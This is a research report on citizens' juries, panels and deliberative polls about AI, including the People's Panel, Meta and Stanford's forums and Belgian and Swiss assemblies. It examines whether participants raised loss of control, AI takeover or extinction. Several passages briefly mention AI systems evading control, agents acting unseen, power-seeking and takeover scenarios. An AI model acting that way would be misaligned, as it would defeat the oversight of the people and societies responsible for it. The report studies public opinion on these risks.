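This is the gravest risk in any of the panel's published conclusions. A weapon is something people use, so members were most likely thinking of terrorists or hostile states. The AI would then be doing what its user wanted, so this would not be loss of control, and such a weapon could kill millions of people without ending humanity. We therefore leave the remark out of the count. However, the phrase is short, and a member who meant AI that turns against people might have accepted it as a summary.

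The subject probably came from the programme. The summit's first roundtable had concluded that the latest models made it slightly easier for unskilled attackers to design biological or chemical weapons, and its chair reported in the same plenary as Teo. But members were already worried about AI in the wrong hands at the first online session, so the summit seems to have made an existing fear more alarming.

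The list also shows that the panel treated present harms and catastrophes as compatible concerns, whereas people who work on AI often argue as though attention to one must reduce attention to the other. After a week on the panel, the eleven members complained that they had heard too little about both social media and mass destruction, although the published list does not show how many of them supported each item.

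### Seven recommendations

The table lists the panel's recommendations, the details the panel gave, and this report's judgement of whether each recommendation could help against a catastrophe.

| Recommendation | Details from the panel | Use against a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| A global governing body for AI | Citizens, impartial experts and governments from across the world, including the global south | Considerable, if it could set limits that countries obeyed |
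| UK governance with citizens at its heart | Specialists provide evidence; government and citizens decide with them | Indirect |
| Awareness raising across society | Risks such as social media addiction, as well as opportunities | Slight |
| A safe transition at work | Training, perhaps paid for by employers through a tax pot | None |
| A continued national conversation | Keep the People's Panel; citizens already make grave decisions on juries | Indirect |
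| Inclusive collaboration | A vision of life in which AI enhances and balances human needs | Too general to judge |
| Transparency at all times | A "black box flight recorder" for AI models | Useful after an accident that people survive |

The global body is the obvious candidate for addressing a worry that participants in Teo's roundtable had raised, that bad actors would get around restrictions on frontier AI. One country cannot prevent that alone, but a body with inspectors and the power to halt a dangerous project might. The panel specified who should sit on the body but not what it should be able to forbid. Its published reasons were cooperation between regulators and a voice for poorer countries. Some members may also have been thinking of weapons of mass destruction, which were on their other list that morning, but nobody made the connection in print.

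The flight recorder is the most original proposal. The Fringe's collection describes it as a tamper-proof record of an AI system's private activity, which investigators could open when the public interest required it. Airlines have become safer partly because investigators learn from each crash. If AI systems first evade control in small ways, a record of how they did it would be valuable. The proposal assumes that people will survive to examine the record, which is reasonable for any accident short of human extinction.

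The panel's seven recommendations omit one of its strongest demands, which was for binding law with consequences for those who broke it. They refer only to "governance" and who should take part in it. Members asked why the UK was doing less than the European Union, and one said, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" A law with penalties would probably do more than awareness raising against both social media companies and reckless developers.

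Involving citizens is the most common theme, appearing in the first, second and fifth recommendations and arguably in the sixth. One member wanted citizens to be able to say "no that's gone too far", which could apply to a dangerous experiment as well as to an intrusive app. Connected by Data also campaigns for citizen involvement, and Schaake had called at the summit for randomly selected citizens to join AI advisory bodies, so the agenda favoured this conclusion from the start. Tennison and Davies attribute the theme to members' experience of the panel. People who have just had a say may well want to keep it, so the agenda and the experience probably both played a part.

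### Balance, time and influence

The Ada Lovelace Institute paid for an independent evaluation. On the Thursday, the evaluator called the panel "highly ambitious", praised the energy and adaptability of the team and members, and was keen to see how the team would draw everything together the next day, the panel's last.

The balance of the agenda is open to criticism because the panel depended heavily on what the Fringe happened to offer. One of the panel's advisers, Lex Harrison, was a director of Milltown Partners, the firm that ran the Fringe, and so had an interest in what the panel said about it. This does not seem to have inhibited members much, since they complained about missing subjects. A more serious problem for this report's question is that no session was reserved for the arguments for and against the claim that people might lose control of AI. A Deliberative Poll would have included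 both sides in its briefing papers.

Time was also short. The lead facilitator, Henrietta Hopkins, had feared that six weeks of preparation would be too little for proper deliberation. She said at the March 2024 event that she had been wrong and had kept strictly to the principles of deliberation, and she planned to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere. One member, Janet, recalled waking at three in the morning to write down questions for the next day, which suggests that members were committed but the timetable was too tight. The organisers are right that 11 beginners reached sensible conclusions about jobs and schools in four days. It is less clear that four days were enough for a risk on which the summit's own experts could not agree.

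Sciencewise recommends a clear link to a coming policy decision, but the panel had no decision to feed into, and the summit was already over when it reported. At the presentation, Antony Walker of techUK, a trade body, told members that theirs was the most important event of his week. Nobody in government is on record as promising to act on the recommendations, and at the March event the organisers said that getting policy makers to take them seriously was still a challenge. Connected by Data responded by asking the organisers of future summits to include a citizens' review in their plans and budgets.

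### The panel after 2023

The panel partly carried out its fifth recommendation by continuing its work. According to Connected by Data's *People’s Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024), members kept meeting monthly on Zoom, which the organisers had not planned, and Connected by Data committed staff time to these meetings until the end of March 2024. Two members opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December 2023. In January 2024 members joined discussions of AI in education, including a conference at a school in Truro.

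Members also advised researchers. According to UKAIRS, a British conference on AI research, they guided work on public voices in AI, including a webtoon called *Let's Talk About AI*, and commented on a workbook for developers who want to involve the public. The University of Sheffield's *Improving AI is reliant on evidence that includes people’s experiences and opinions* credits them with a large contribution to an evidence review that a Sheffield researcher presented in Parliament. The review examined whether research on public attitudes to AI includes people it usually overlooks.

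## Meta's Community Forums, 2023 to 2026: chatbots, agents and AI glasses

On 28 and 29 October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online forum in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave. Meta held similar forums on AI agents in 2024 and on AI glasses in 2025.

Meta's forums are Deliberative Polls, so they measured opinion far more precisely than the five British exercises did, but they gave participants less say over the subject. Participants rated proposals that other people had written, whereas the People's Panel could complain that it had heard too little about weapons of mass destruction. None of the proposals or findings below counts as a mention of loss of control or extinction.

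### How a list of proposals sets the agenda

Meta chooses the topics, looking for ones that matter to society, involve hard trade-offs and affect a whole area of policy, not just one product. It then develops the briefing material with Stanford and other outside experts.

This material centers on specific proposals, each with background information and arguments for and against. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, count 38 proposals for the 2023 forum, such as "AI chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default". An advisory committee vetted the material and supplied many of the experts who later answered questions.

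Participants rate most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) before and after they discuss them. Software moderates the small groups. It manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk, intervenes when someone is rude, moves the group to the next proposal and, near the end, helps it agree on questions for the experts. A control group that doesn't attend also rates the proposals twice, which shows whether opinions would have changed anyway.

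The method is good at ensuring that each proposal is presented in a balanced way, because participants see the arguments for and against it, but it does not ensure a balanced choice of proposals. An advisory committee can check that the arguments about a chatbot's sense of humour are fair without asking why the proposals cover humour but not loss of control.

Neither Chang and colleagues' chapters on the proposals nor the American report on AI glasses includes the questions that groups sent to the experts. Judging by the RSA's jury, a fear of runaway AI would be most likely to appear in those questions.

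### Chatbots in 2023

The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to find the participants and a control group of 1,108. About one in ten of those interviewed took part. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education. Chang and colleagues regard them as generalisable to each country, but weighting can't fully correct for differences between people who are willing to spend a weekend discussing chatbots and people who aren't.

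The table sorts the proposals by the risk they address. Each range runs from the lowest country figure to the highest.

| Risk | What the proposals covered | One result after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Whether chatbots should admit to being bots, seem human, or secretly help with someone's love life | 64% to 79% opposed making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling users |
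| Loss of privacy | Use of past conversations and online activity | 78% to 88% accepted the use of past conversations if users knew and could delete them |
| Wrong or one-sided information | Which sources and perspectives chatbots should use | 61% to 70% favoured national perspectives unless these conflicted with human rights |
| Offensive or erratic answers | Edgy humour and predictability | 66% to 73% wanted chatbots to be predictable and inoffensive by default |
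| Emotional dependence and manipulation | Romance, emotional cues and drawing out users' deepest feelings | 73% to 78% wanted chatbots to offer friendship only |
| Straying from the task | Whether chatbots may answer questions outside their purpose | 52% to 68% wanted task-based chatbots to keep to their task |

Some opinions changed considerably over the weekend. In the United States, opposition to chatbots using past conversations without telling the user rose from 36% to 52%. In Spain, the share who wanted humanlike chatbots rose from 38% to 54%. The share of American participants who thought a chatbot with an entertaining personality should stick to it rose from 43% to 58%, but much of this increase came from people who had previously answered "don't know".

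Two groups of proposals use language that also appears in discussions of AI safety. One group concerns predictability. In every country, at least 69% of participants ended up agreeing that users should control how predictable a chatbot is. These proposals contrasted "predictable" with "edgy", so they addressed the risk of a joke going too far, rather than the serious danger of a powerful system whose behaviour nobody can predict.

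The other group concerns keeping a chatbot to its intended use, which here meant limiting its topics of conversation. Safety researchers also want AI systems to stay within the limits their makers set, but a participant who wanted a banking chatbot to refuse questions about football was not expressing a fear that it might escape human control.

Chang and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with eight general statements about chatbots. Five described problems: wrong answers, privacy, bias, fake news, and students losing the ability to think critically. Three described benefits: saving companies time, making people more creative and reducing loneliness. None was about loss of control or extinction. The statement about students comes closest to these, since the Royal Society's participants had feared that people would permanently lose the ability to reach their own conclusions.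 Agreement with that statement fell in all four countries, most in Brazil, from 60% to 53%.

The five knowledge questions were equally practical. In Germany, for example, the share who knew that chatbot "hallucinations" are false information rose from 40% to 60%.

None of the questions was about losing control of AI, so only a record of the discussions could show whether participants feared it. The chapters on the proposals give ratings and Chang and colleagues' interpretations of them, but not the arguments for and against or what the groups discussed. There must have been at least 150 groups of eight to ten people, and very likely someone in them mentioned a film about killer robots.

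### Agents in 2024

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) describes AI agents as AI that responds to a request by acting on the user's behalf. In October 2024, Meta and Stanford asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey how these agents should interact with users and how much they should do without being asked. The forum had 887 participants and a control group of 1,033.

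Agents were a more promising subject for this count than chatbots, because a system that acts can do things its user did not intend. The nineteen proposals approached that possibility from the user's side. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, participants considered three main kinds of risk:

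- *Privacy.* They wanted users to choose actively whether an agent remembers their behaviour and preferences, instead of finding that it does so by default.
- *Deception and manipulation.* They wanted users to know when an agent was picking up on their emotions or responding in a humanlike way. If an agent helped with a relationship, they thought the other person should know too.
- *Unwanted or unseen actions.* They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing anything, and to be open about the tasks they completed.

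The brief describes these preferences but doesn't give the size of the shifts. Participants became less likely to agree that more proactive agents are intrusive, and more likely to agree that agents help people be creative. The later report on AI glasses gives figures for the broader question of whether AI has positive effects on people's own lives. The share who thought so rose from 76% to 88% in Turkey, from 71% to 83% in India and from 77% to 89% in Nigeria, but hardly changed in South Africa. These answers are about personal benefit, and someone who finds an AI agent very useful may still worry about where the technology is heading.

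Participants were less comfortable with agents completing tasks autonomously when users could not see what the agents were doing. This is the finding closest to loss of control, but the participants' remedy was transparency for the user, so it belongs under human oversight of decisions.

Meta's summary also gave less weight than Stanford's brief to participants' discomfort with agents' unseen actions. *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* omits this discomfort from its main findings, which are that participants supported agents adapted to local cultures and, as long as transparency and user controls were in place, personalised agents.

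In its commentary on the results, Meta describes "personal superintelligence" as "on the horizon" and predicts that AI products will be powerful and "deeply empowering". Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people, and it is the technology that people who fear extinction have most in mind. Meta presents it only as a benefit. It would have been a good subject for a forum, but nothing in CDDRL's summary of the proposals suggests that anyone asked the 887 participants whether they wanted it.

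### Agents again, with six companies

In November 2025, Stanford held what it called the first Industry-Wide Forum, where 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and use AI agents. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* had announced it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal. DoorDash and Microsoft joined later. All six companies publicly backed the forum, but the lab's *People Shaping AI* does not say whether all of them paid for it, or how much.

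The reviewers who vetted the briefing for balance included staff of two non-profits, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from two Indian institutions. Some reviewers also answered participants' questions.

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent finalised an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. The lab's announcement gives no percentages for these findings.

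Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports its findings on risk under the heading "Consent, Autonomy, and Human Oversight". Participants accepted an agent's autonomy once the user had consented to it and could check the result. The RSA jurors took a similar view of automated decisions, but they wanted a doctor or police officer to do the checking instead of the user.

Having six companies makes it less likely that one firm's plans will determine the questions. But it does little to widen the range of risks discussed, because companies that want to sell or use agents all want to learn what would make customers trust them. The lab has announced a second industry-wide forum for 2026, with more companies and a broader discussion.

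### AI glasses, now and in ten years

Also in November 2025, Meta and Stanford held a forum on AI glasses, which can process and record what the wearer sees. The results appeared in June 2026. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* reports 550 participants, 300 from the United States and 250 from India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's American report gives the exact American figure as 319.

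The table groups the main proposals by risk and shows how American opinion changed.

| Risk | Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording people without consent | Glasses always process their surroundings and decide for themselves what to capture | 55% opposed | 73% opposed |
| Cheating at school, leaks of data at work | The workplace or school decides how people use glasses there | 63% in favour | 80% in favour |
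| Misuse in public | There are no rules for public places | 48% opposed | 65% opposed |
| Interference in private life | Governments decide how people use glasses in private | 69% opposed | 74% opposed |
| Handing decisions to a machine | The AI assistant decides how people use glasses in public | 60% opposed | 66% opposed |

The first three rows contain the largest shifts. The lab summarises what people said about each subject, which Chang and colleagues did not do in 2023. Participants worried about bystanders who had not agreed to be recorded, thieves getting hold of sensitive data, and companies or governments using the footage to watch people. They made exceptions for emergencies and for disabled people, who might need glasses that interpret their surroundings without constantly asking permission.

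Of the forums' reported proposals, the one in the last row comes closest to the question of whether people should hand authority to AI. Most American participants rejected it in public, at work and at home. Their answer does not count as a mention of loss of control, because the organisers supplied the idea and the wearer could take off the assistant. It does suggest that people dislike letting a machine set its own rules, even when little is at stake.

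Participants also considered a future ten years away, which Meta's other forums on AI are not reported to have done. The scenario changed how many people wore AI glasses but left open how capable the AI would be. Many participants raised the AI's capability themselves, and expected it to be better at operating autonomously by then. One was confident that "there will be settings just like there are with our computer and our phone". People who worry about loss of control reject that assumption. Others feared losing their critical thinking skills and personal autonomy, which might count as loss of control under the Singapore Consensus's broader definition, but not under the narrower rule. Opinions in this scenario were nearly the same as for the present, with 83% of Americans wanting the wearer to control what the glasses process and record.

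The briefing explained frontier AI, the subject of the Bletchley Park summit, and the share of Americans who could pick an accurate description of it rose from 51% to 79%. The lab's list of what the briefing covered includes definitions, uses and limitations but not the dangers that had brought governments to the summit, though the briefing could easily have covered those too.

Participants could also ask a chatbot questions before the event. It drew only on the briefing material and would not answer questions about anything else. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), 85% of Indian participants and 57% of American participants used it. This is a sensible way to help people understand a long document without exposing them to false information. But the chatbot would not have answered questions about loss of control unless the briefing covered it.

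Jobs show how much such a list can matter. Participants in the Royal Society's and RSA's exercises repeatedly brought up unemployment, though it was on neither agenda. The glasses forum was partly about work, but the questions in the American report are about whether glasses would help people do their jobs and develop skills. The share of Americans who thought glasses would be valuable for learning office work rose from 45% to 55%, but the report has no question about losing office jobs.

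### Control for the user, control for society

Almost every forum concluded that people want control over the AI they use. This is different from society's control over AI, which is what "loss of control" refers to. A user has control over an AI agent that pays their household bills if it must ask before each payment and they can switch it off. Society has control over AI only if companies and governments can correct or withdraw such systems when they behave dangerously, including systems that belong to somebody else.

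User control contributes something to wider control of AI. An agent that waits for approval can do less damage than one that does not, and people used to giving approval may object when companies remove that step. But approval protects people only as long as the agent actually waits for it, and people cannot protect themselves from someone else's dangerous AI by changing their own settings.

The two kinds of control can conflict. In 2023, participants considered a proposal that users should be free to interact with chatbots however they like, within the law. After discussion, 64% of Brazilian participants and 42% of American participants agreed. A user with complete freedom over a powerful system could tell it to do something terrible, so society may have to give users less control in order to control AI.

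In the glasses forum, 68% of Americans thought people should decide for themselves how to use the glasses in public, and 39% thought governments should decide. These answers don't show that Americans would also leave dangerous AI to individual choice, because someone may well trust their neighbours with glasses but not with a biological weapon.

### A company's questions about its own products

An obvious objection to these forums is that Meta chose questions about its own products. Neither the 2023 list nor the American questions on glasses covers whether Meta should make the product at all. Participants could vote to make a chatbot more polite or to improve how the glasses work, and a company can present either result as support for its plans.

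This objection is partly unfair. The lists included options that a company would be unlikely to test for marketing. Only 24% of Americans wanted companies to decide how people use AI glasses in public, and only 15% wanted companies to decide how people use them in private. Stanford also published the 2023 finding that opposition to the secret use of past conversations grew in all four countries. The control groups and outside vetting also make it hard to argue that Meta simply bought the answers it wanted.

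Meta's best reply is that a company can act on opinions about whether chatbots should remember conversations, because it decides how its chatbots work. The People's Panel had no such decision to inform. Specific questions also suit a weekend's discussion better than general ones, and most participants had used a chatbot and could judge from experience.

The reply is a good defence of the questions Meta asked, but a poor defence of leaving others out. Meta also decides how capable its AI models should be, what tests they must pass and whether to release them. A proposal that no company should release a system it might be unable to shut down would have concerned one of these decisions. It would also have met all three of Meta's criteria for a topic, arguably better than glasses did, since Meta says it wants subjects that go beyond a single product. The forums are therefore useful evidence of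 how people want chatbots, agents and glasses to treat them, but almost no evidence of whether those people fear losing control of AI.

### What Meta says it has changed

Meta names one product change on its main page about the forums. It says an earlier forum on bullying in the metaverse (Meta's virtual worlds) played a direct role in its decision to offer creators "mute assist", which detects speech automatically in public worlds. Meta's pages on the 2024 forum and the industry-wide forum summarise findings but name no resulting changes. Meta may have used the answers without saying so, and it warns that putting them into practice can take time and affect several decisions. But the practical defence of its questions would be stronger if Meta could point to a chatbot or agent that works differently because of the answers.

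In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the two organisations announced changes to the programme, promising more information about how Meta uses the results and calls to tell past participants what became of their input. They also said that Meta was supporting independent researchers who would study the data and publish papers on the deliberations. Stanford has transcripts of at least some discussions, since its report on glasses draws on them. Researchers with access to the transcripts could search for fears that the questionnaires did not cover.

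## Other public dialogues on AI as a check on the six

Five of the six exercises took place in the United Kingdom, and Meta ran the other. Loss of control and extinction may be missing from their recommendations because of how British organisers work or what Meta wanted to know. Other convenors, including an engineering academy, an American non-profit, the Belgian government and a Swiss university, have taken different approaches.

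### Belfast, where an expert brought up takeover

Between March 2024 and July 2025, the Royal Academy of Engineering held five People's AI Stewardship Summits, in Belfast, Glasgow, Liverpool, Swansea and London. The Academy's *What are the People's AI Summits?* describes them as public dialogues about people's hopes, fears and expectations of AI. The Academy's regional Enterprise Hubs, which support start-ups, co-hosted them, and professionals took part alongside members of the public. The firm We Are Cognitive wrote up each event as a short illustrated record, so the records include only remarks that caught a scribe's attention.

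The Belfast summit, held on 5 March 2024, was about what local people wanted from AI. Its record, the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Peoples AI Stewardship Summit* (2024), gives no attendance figure, but eight groups presented posters. At an online meeting beforehand, participants watched a video in which the computer scientist Mike Wooldridge explained that some people use AI to mean "the Hollywood dream" of machines at least as capable as humans, while he uses it to mean tools that do specific tasks.

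Mhairi Aitken, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, gave the opening talk. She covered biased image generators, a fabricated photograph of Donald Trump's arrest, and AI's use of energy and water. The record also includes rumours that AI threatens humanity's existence and will eventually act on its own decisions and "take over", which Aitken considered sensationalised science fiction.

This passage comes in the account of Aitken's talk, before the discussion opened to the floor, so she almost certainly introduced the subject herself. That makes it a supplied mention of takeover. Participants next talked about how little technology companies disclose, then about misuse and regulation. The record contains no reply to her about existential risk. People may have agreed with her, felt the matter was closed, or said something the scribe left out.

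Aitken reasonably spent little time on existential risk, since her slot was short and her audience mostly needed to hear about AI already in use. But her verdict was more dismissive than the RSA jury's briefing, which had put general AI decades away. It also went further than the evidence supported. Four months earlier, the roundtable on loss of control at Bletchley Park had concluded that nobody could yet rule out an existential threat from future AI. Anyone in Belfast who arrived with that worry would have had to contradict the invited expert in front of everyone to raise it.

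Later, three people who work with AI commented on the posters. They were pleased that the discussions had not gone down a dystopian "terminator path". That is weak evidence of what participants feared, since they had been asked to depict a future they would like. Participants had also written down their fears earlier in the day, but the record doesn't include them. It does include their wishes, among them a strong watchdog, global regulation and a three-day working week. In the closing discussion, someone insisted that moral responsibility should lie "with the human and never with the machine", which is a call for human oversight of decisions.

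### Two faint traces in Glasgow and Liverpool

The Glasgow summit followed on 9 October 2024. Michael Rovatsos, a professor of AI, compared AI with cars, for which society has long had rules and institutions. The Royal Academy of Engineering's record, also titled *Peoples AI Stewardship Summit* (2024), this time summarises the fears participants wrote down. A couple of people "mentioned extreme, dystopian scenarios", but most worried about everyday matters such as data security, deepfakes and relying too much on technology.

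Nothing in the recorded part of Rovatsos's talk resembles a dystopia, so these few people probably raised the idea themselves. The scribe did not say what the scenarios were. They could have involved a police state, for example, so the remark is too vague to count, though it fits the guess that a small minority arrive at such events with fears of this kind. The scenarios do not reappear in the accounts of the posters or the final discussion.

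The Liverpool dialogue on 30 January 2025 was mainly about health and transport. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist, spoke about bias, environmental costs and accountability. One group then made a poster of a precarious tower of eggs. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *People's AI Stewardship Summit* (2025) explains that the eggs symbolised the need to balance innovation against "the risks of loss of control, bias, and misuse".

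The Liverpool record uses the specialists' own term and lists it separately from misuse, as a specialist would. But the wording may be the note-taker's. Other people that day worried about having little control over their data, and about governments or criminals using AI to control the public. The group may also have included professionals, who according to the record were especially concerned about regulation. The Liverpool phrase is a stronger candidate than Ipsos MORI's "relinquishing control to machines", but it has the same defect, so for consistency it is not counted either. Participants were much clearer about hospitals, with one saying, "I don't want AI to have the final say."

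### A thousand Americans rank the risks

None of the six exercises showed how people respond when an organiser presents loss of control as one risk among many. The Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, presented it that way in June 2023. *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports on 1,000 people chosen to match the US population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI had promised to consider the results and respond.

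Each participant saw pairs of statements about what they might want to ensure in "making AI safe for the public" and chose the one they preferred from each pair. They could also add statements for others to vote on. After moderation there were 136 statements, 92 written by the organisers and 44 by participants. Participants had only the statements to inform them, with no expert briefing of the kind a jury gets, and most never discussed the subject with anyone, so this was closer to a survey than to a dialogue.

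The Collective Intelligence Project sorted the statements into 15 categories and ranked the categories by how often their statements won. "Advanced AI" came sixth, with ten statements, including ones about AI agents "taking over" or developing survival instincts. Four categories cover ways to manage risks, such as oversight and governance. Among the other 11, which each name a kind of risk, advanced AI came third, behind misuse and poor performance. It ranked above unequal treatment, the category that includes privacy, and the one that includes jobs.

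That order is surprising because jobs, bias and privacy came up constantly in the six exercises, and takeover hardly ever did. People who seldom mention a danger unprompted may still rate it as serious when they see it in a list. The ranking is weak evidence, though, because a statement's success depended heavily on its wording. "That it is used to help (not hurt) people" came fourth out of 136, but probably very few people would vote against it. The claim that AI models are dangerous and need regulating "like nuclear weapons" came third from bottom, but some voters may have objected only to the comparison.

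The source of the ten statements is unclear. The organisers wrote about two thirds of all the statements, so they probably wrote at least some of these. Moderators also removed suggestions they could not act on, such as that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". The record could therefore leave out people who feared AI so much that they wanted nobody to build it.

Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI, mostly about relying too heavily on AI. One imagined a time when AI would make every decision better than people could. If the government and others relied on it, this participant said, people would "lose control over our life", which might be better but was frightening. The remark falls outside the narrower rule because the speaker described people handing over control and did not suggest that they would be unable to take it back. Under the Singapore Consensus's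 broader definition, it is one of the clearest mentions of loss of control in any of these records. Participants had raised overreliance themselves, in the statement that came first out of the 136.

Overreliance became one of the Collective Intelligence Project's six recommendations, and OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation. The proposed tests would measure whether users believe false answers or lose skills, but not whether a government had come to depend on AI too much to stop using it. The recommendations do not cover advanced AI because they concentrate on priorities that ranked higher, though in an appendix the Project suggests testing models for power-seeking and "existentially risky" behaviour.

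### Sixty Belgians who chose their own themes

A convenor who supplies a list of risks partly decides the result. The Belgian government tried to avoid this when it held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. According to the Belgian Presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers sent 16,200 invitations and drew 60 people by lot from the 1,170 who accepted. The panel met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April. It considered how AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities AI brings, and what Europe should focus on over the next five years.

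The panel began by trying out 15 existing applications, in fields such as health, defence and the media, and questioning experts. The organisers chose not to open with a lecture on AI and its challenges because that would have imposed a framework. The members then chose the themes for the remaining weekends: climate, health, work, education, democracy and media, defence and security, and Europe's place in the world.

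They had more freedom over the subject than participants in any of the six exercises, but they did not choose loss of control. Their nine key messages concern lost jobs, education, monopolies, research, the energy AI consumes, deepfakes, Europe's dependence on foreign technology, global agreements and human contact. The report does not mention human extinction or machines taking over. Its one warning about "losing control" refers to control over which AI products are developed, since most of the companies are outside Europe.

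A few passages come closer. In a poem in the introduction, a member called Jonny compares AI to TNT and the splitting of the atom and writes that "the genie is out of the bottle". The image suggests something nobody can put back, but he goes on to ask people to make the right choices, so the danger lies in what they do with AI. The panel also wanted every profession to keep enough knowledge to take over if a cyberattack or power cut stopped the AI. That would also help a society that wanted to switch off a dangerous system, though the panel was thinking of systems that fail.

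The panel was more trusting of AI in war than in medicine, where it wanted people to make the final decision. In war, it wanted ultimate responsibility to stay with humans, but it could accept a machine's decision if people had been involved at the input stage and checked its data. It also thought that a machine, having no emotions, might sometimes choose not to fight.

The panel's silence on runaway AI probably means that the fear was not widely shared among its members. They drafted the messages themselves and approved them almost unanimously, a procedure that tends to eliminate fears held by only three or four people. But they were willing to print unfinished ideas. Their chapter on the economy includes a disclaimer that they had not reached a fully developed vision, and they could have included a widely shared fear of runaway AI on the same terms. However, the panel started from a set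 of working products and looked five years ahead, which made the present easier to discuss than the distant future.

The panel also filled in the same questionnaire at the start and the end. Scores run from 1, complete disagreement, to 5, complete agreement.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
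| AI will have a major impact on my daily life | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Members became less worried, as the organisers of the RSA jury and the People's Panel thought theirs had, and this report gives figures for the change. However, it mentions no control group, and the dialogue's organisers caution that the figures apply only to these participants. It is also unclear from the answers which worry eased. Members rated the threat to employment much lower at the end, yet their first key message still asked that AI help people "without replacing them".

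### A Swiss assembly on AI's autonomy

The conclusions of a 2025 citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland were closer to the subject than the Belgians' were. *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, from the AI Center at EPFL (the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne), reports that 40 randomly selected residents took part, that a survey of 734 people also informed the report, and that the result was 20 proposals centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control". The center's *AI, good servant, bad master* lists proposals including a law and educational tools to protect data, a Federal Office for AI, and preparation for job losses.

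The title adapts an old proverb that fire is a bad master, which suggests something nobody can stop, but the preamble's explanation is less dramatic. According to the EPFL AI Center, participants did not want AI to make decisions in their place. They called for limits on how far AI systems can decide autonomously, and wanted people to control AI rather than depend on it. Their stated reason concerns who decides, so the demand belongs under human oversight of decisions. But a general limit on AI systems' autonomy would be a more useful safeguard against loss of control than requiring a doctor to sign off on a scan, and the reference to dependence brings the demand within the Singapore Consensus's broader definition of loss of control.

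### Narrower exercises and a review of 300 studies

Many other convenors have chosen a specific subject. The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI brought together 40 randomly selected residents online for eight days. *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* (Zhang, 2024) presents the assembly as an answer to a few powerful people deciding AI's future behind closed doors. According to George Washington University's *Public Opinion on AI*, the assembly examined uses of AI that included administration, health, search and face recognition, much as the Royal Society's dialogue did. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), written for the British government, reports on a dialogue about the skills people may need, which gives participants even less reason to discuss losing control of AI.

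In spring 2026, 99 people from government, the NHS, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public met in Edinburgh for a day. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes their recommendations on skills, infrastructure and health data. They also wanted the UK to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI. A permanent body could spend one meeting on loss of control and cover other subjects at the rest, which would be hard for a four-day jury.

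Public Voices in AI, the project that the People's Panel advised, reviewed over 300 studies from around the world. According to UKAIRS, the reviewers wanted to know what people think and feel about AI, whom the research includes and excludes, and how this affects what anyone can know. The UKAIRS summary does not list the concerns recorded in the studies, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the pattern in the six exercises. The project also surveyed more than 3,500 people in the UK and over 4,000 AI researchers worldwide. It asked the researchers about AI's benefits and harms and about what they thought the public believed.

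## How often loss of control and extinction came up, and who raised them

Participants in two of the six exercises, the Royal Society dialogue and the RSA jury, are on record as raising loss of control over AI or an AI takeover. The People's Panel on AI may be a third. Takeover clearly comes up only in the RSA's record, and no participant in any of the six records mentions human extinction by name. None of the six exercises ended with a recommendation or closing finding about loss of control or extinction.

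These figures count exercises, not remarks, so the RSA jurors' six questions add no more to the total than the single question from Birmingham at the Royal Society's dialogue. A count of remarks would mostly measure how often each editor quoted participants, and one juror could have asked all six questions.

### The six exercises side by side

"Not known" marks a cell that the published record cannot fill.

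| Exercise | Main risks discussed | Extinction or takeover | Control over self-learning, general or malicious AI | Source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Society dialogue | Accidents, lost jobs and skills, loss of human contact, wrong labels | None recorded | One question, about a machine that goes on teaching itself ethics | Not known | Body of the report only |
| RSA and DeepMind jury | Bias, wrong decisions, misuse of data, lost jobs, lack of accountability | One question, about "Terminator-style" AI | Five questions | Organisers supplied one of the six; not known for the rest | No condition about it |
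| ICO juries | Wrong decisions, prejudice, decisions nobody can explain | None recorded | None recorded | Nothing to trace | No finding about it |
| Citizens' Biometrics Council | Surveillance, bias, lack of consent, insecure data, weak regulation | None recorded | None recorded | Nothing to trace | No recommendation about it |
| People's Panel on AI | Lost jobs, inequality, misuse of data, loss of human contact, AI as a weapon | Possibly one, about "robots taking over" | None recorded from members, though the summit recording covered it | Not known for the possible mention; organisers supplied the recording | No recommendation about it |
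| Meta's Community Forums | Deception, loss of privacy, emotional dependence, agents acting unseen | None in the published results; not known for most discussions | The same | Nothing to trace | No result about it |

The record shows who introduced a subject in only two cases, and both times it was the organisers. A speaker's remark about narrow AI prompted one RSA juror to ask about general AI, and the People's Panel almost certainly heard about loss of control from the summit recording. No mention can be shown to have come from participants, although the other five from the RSA's jury probably did.

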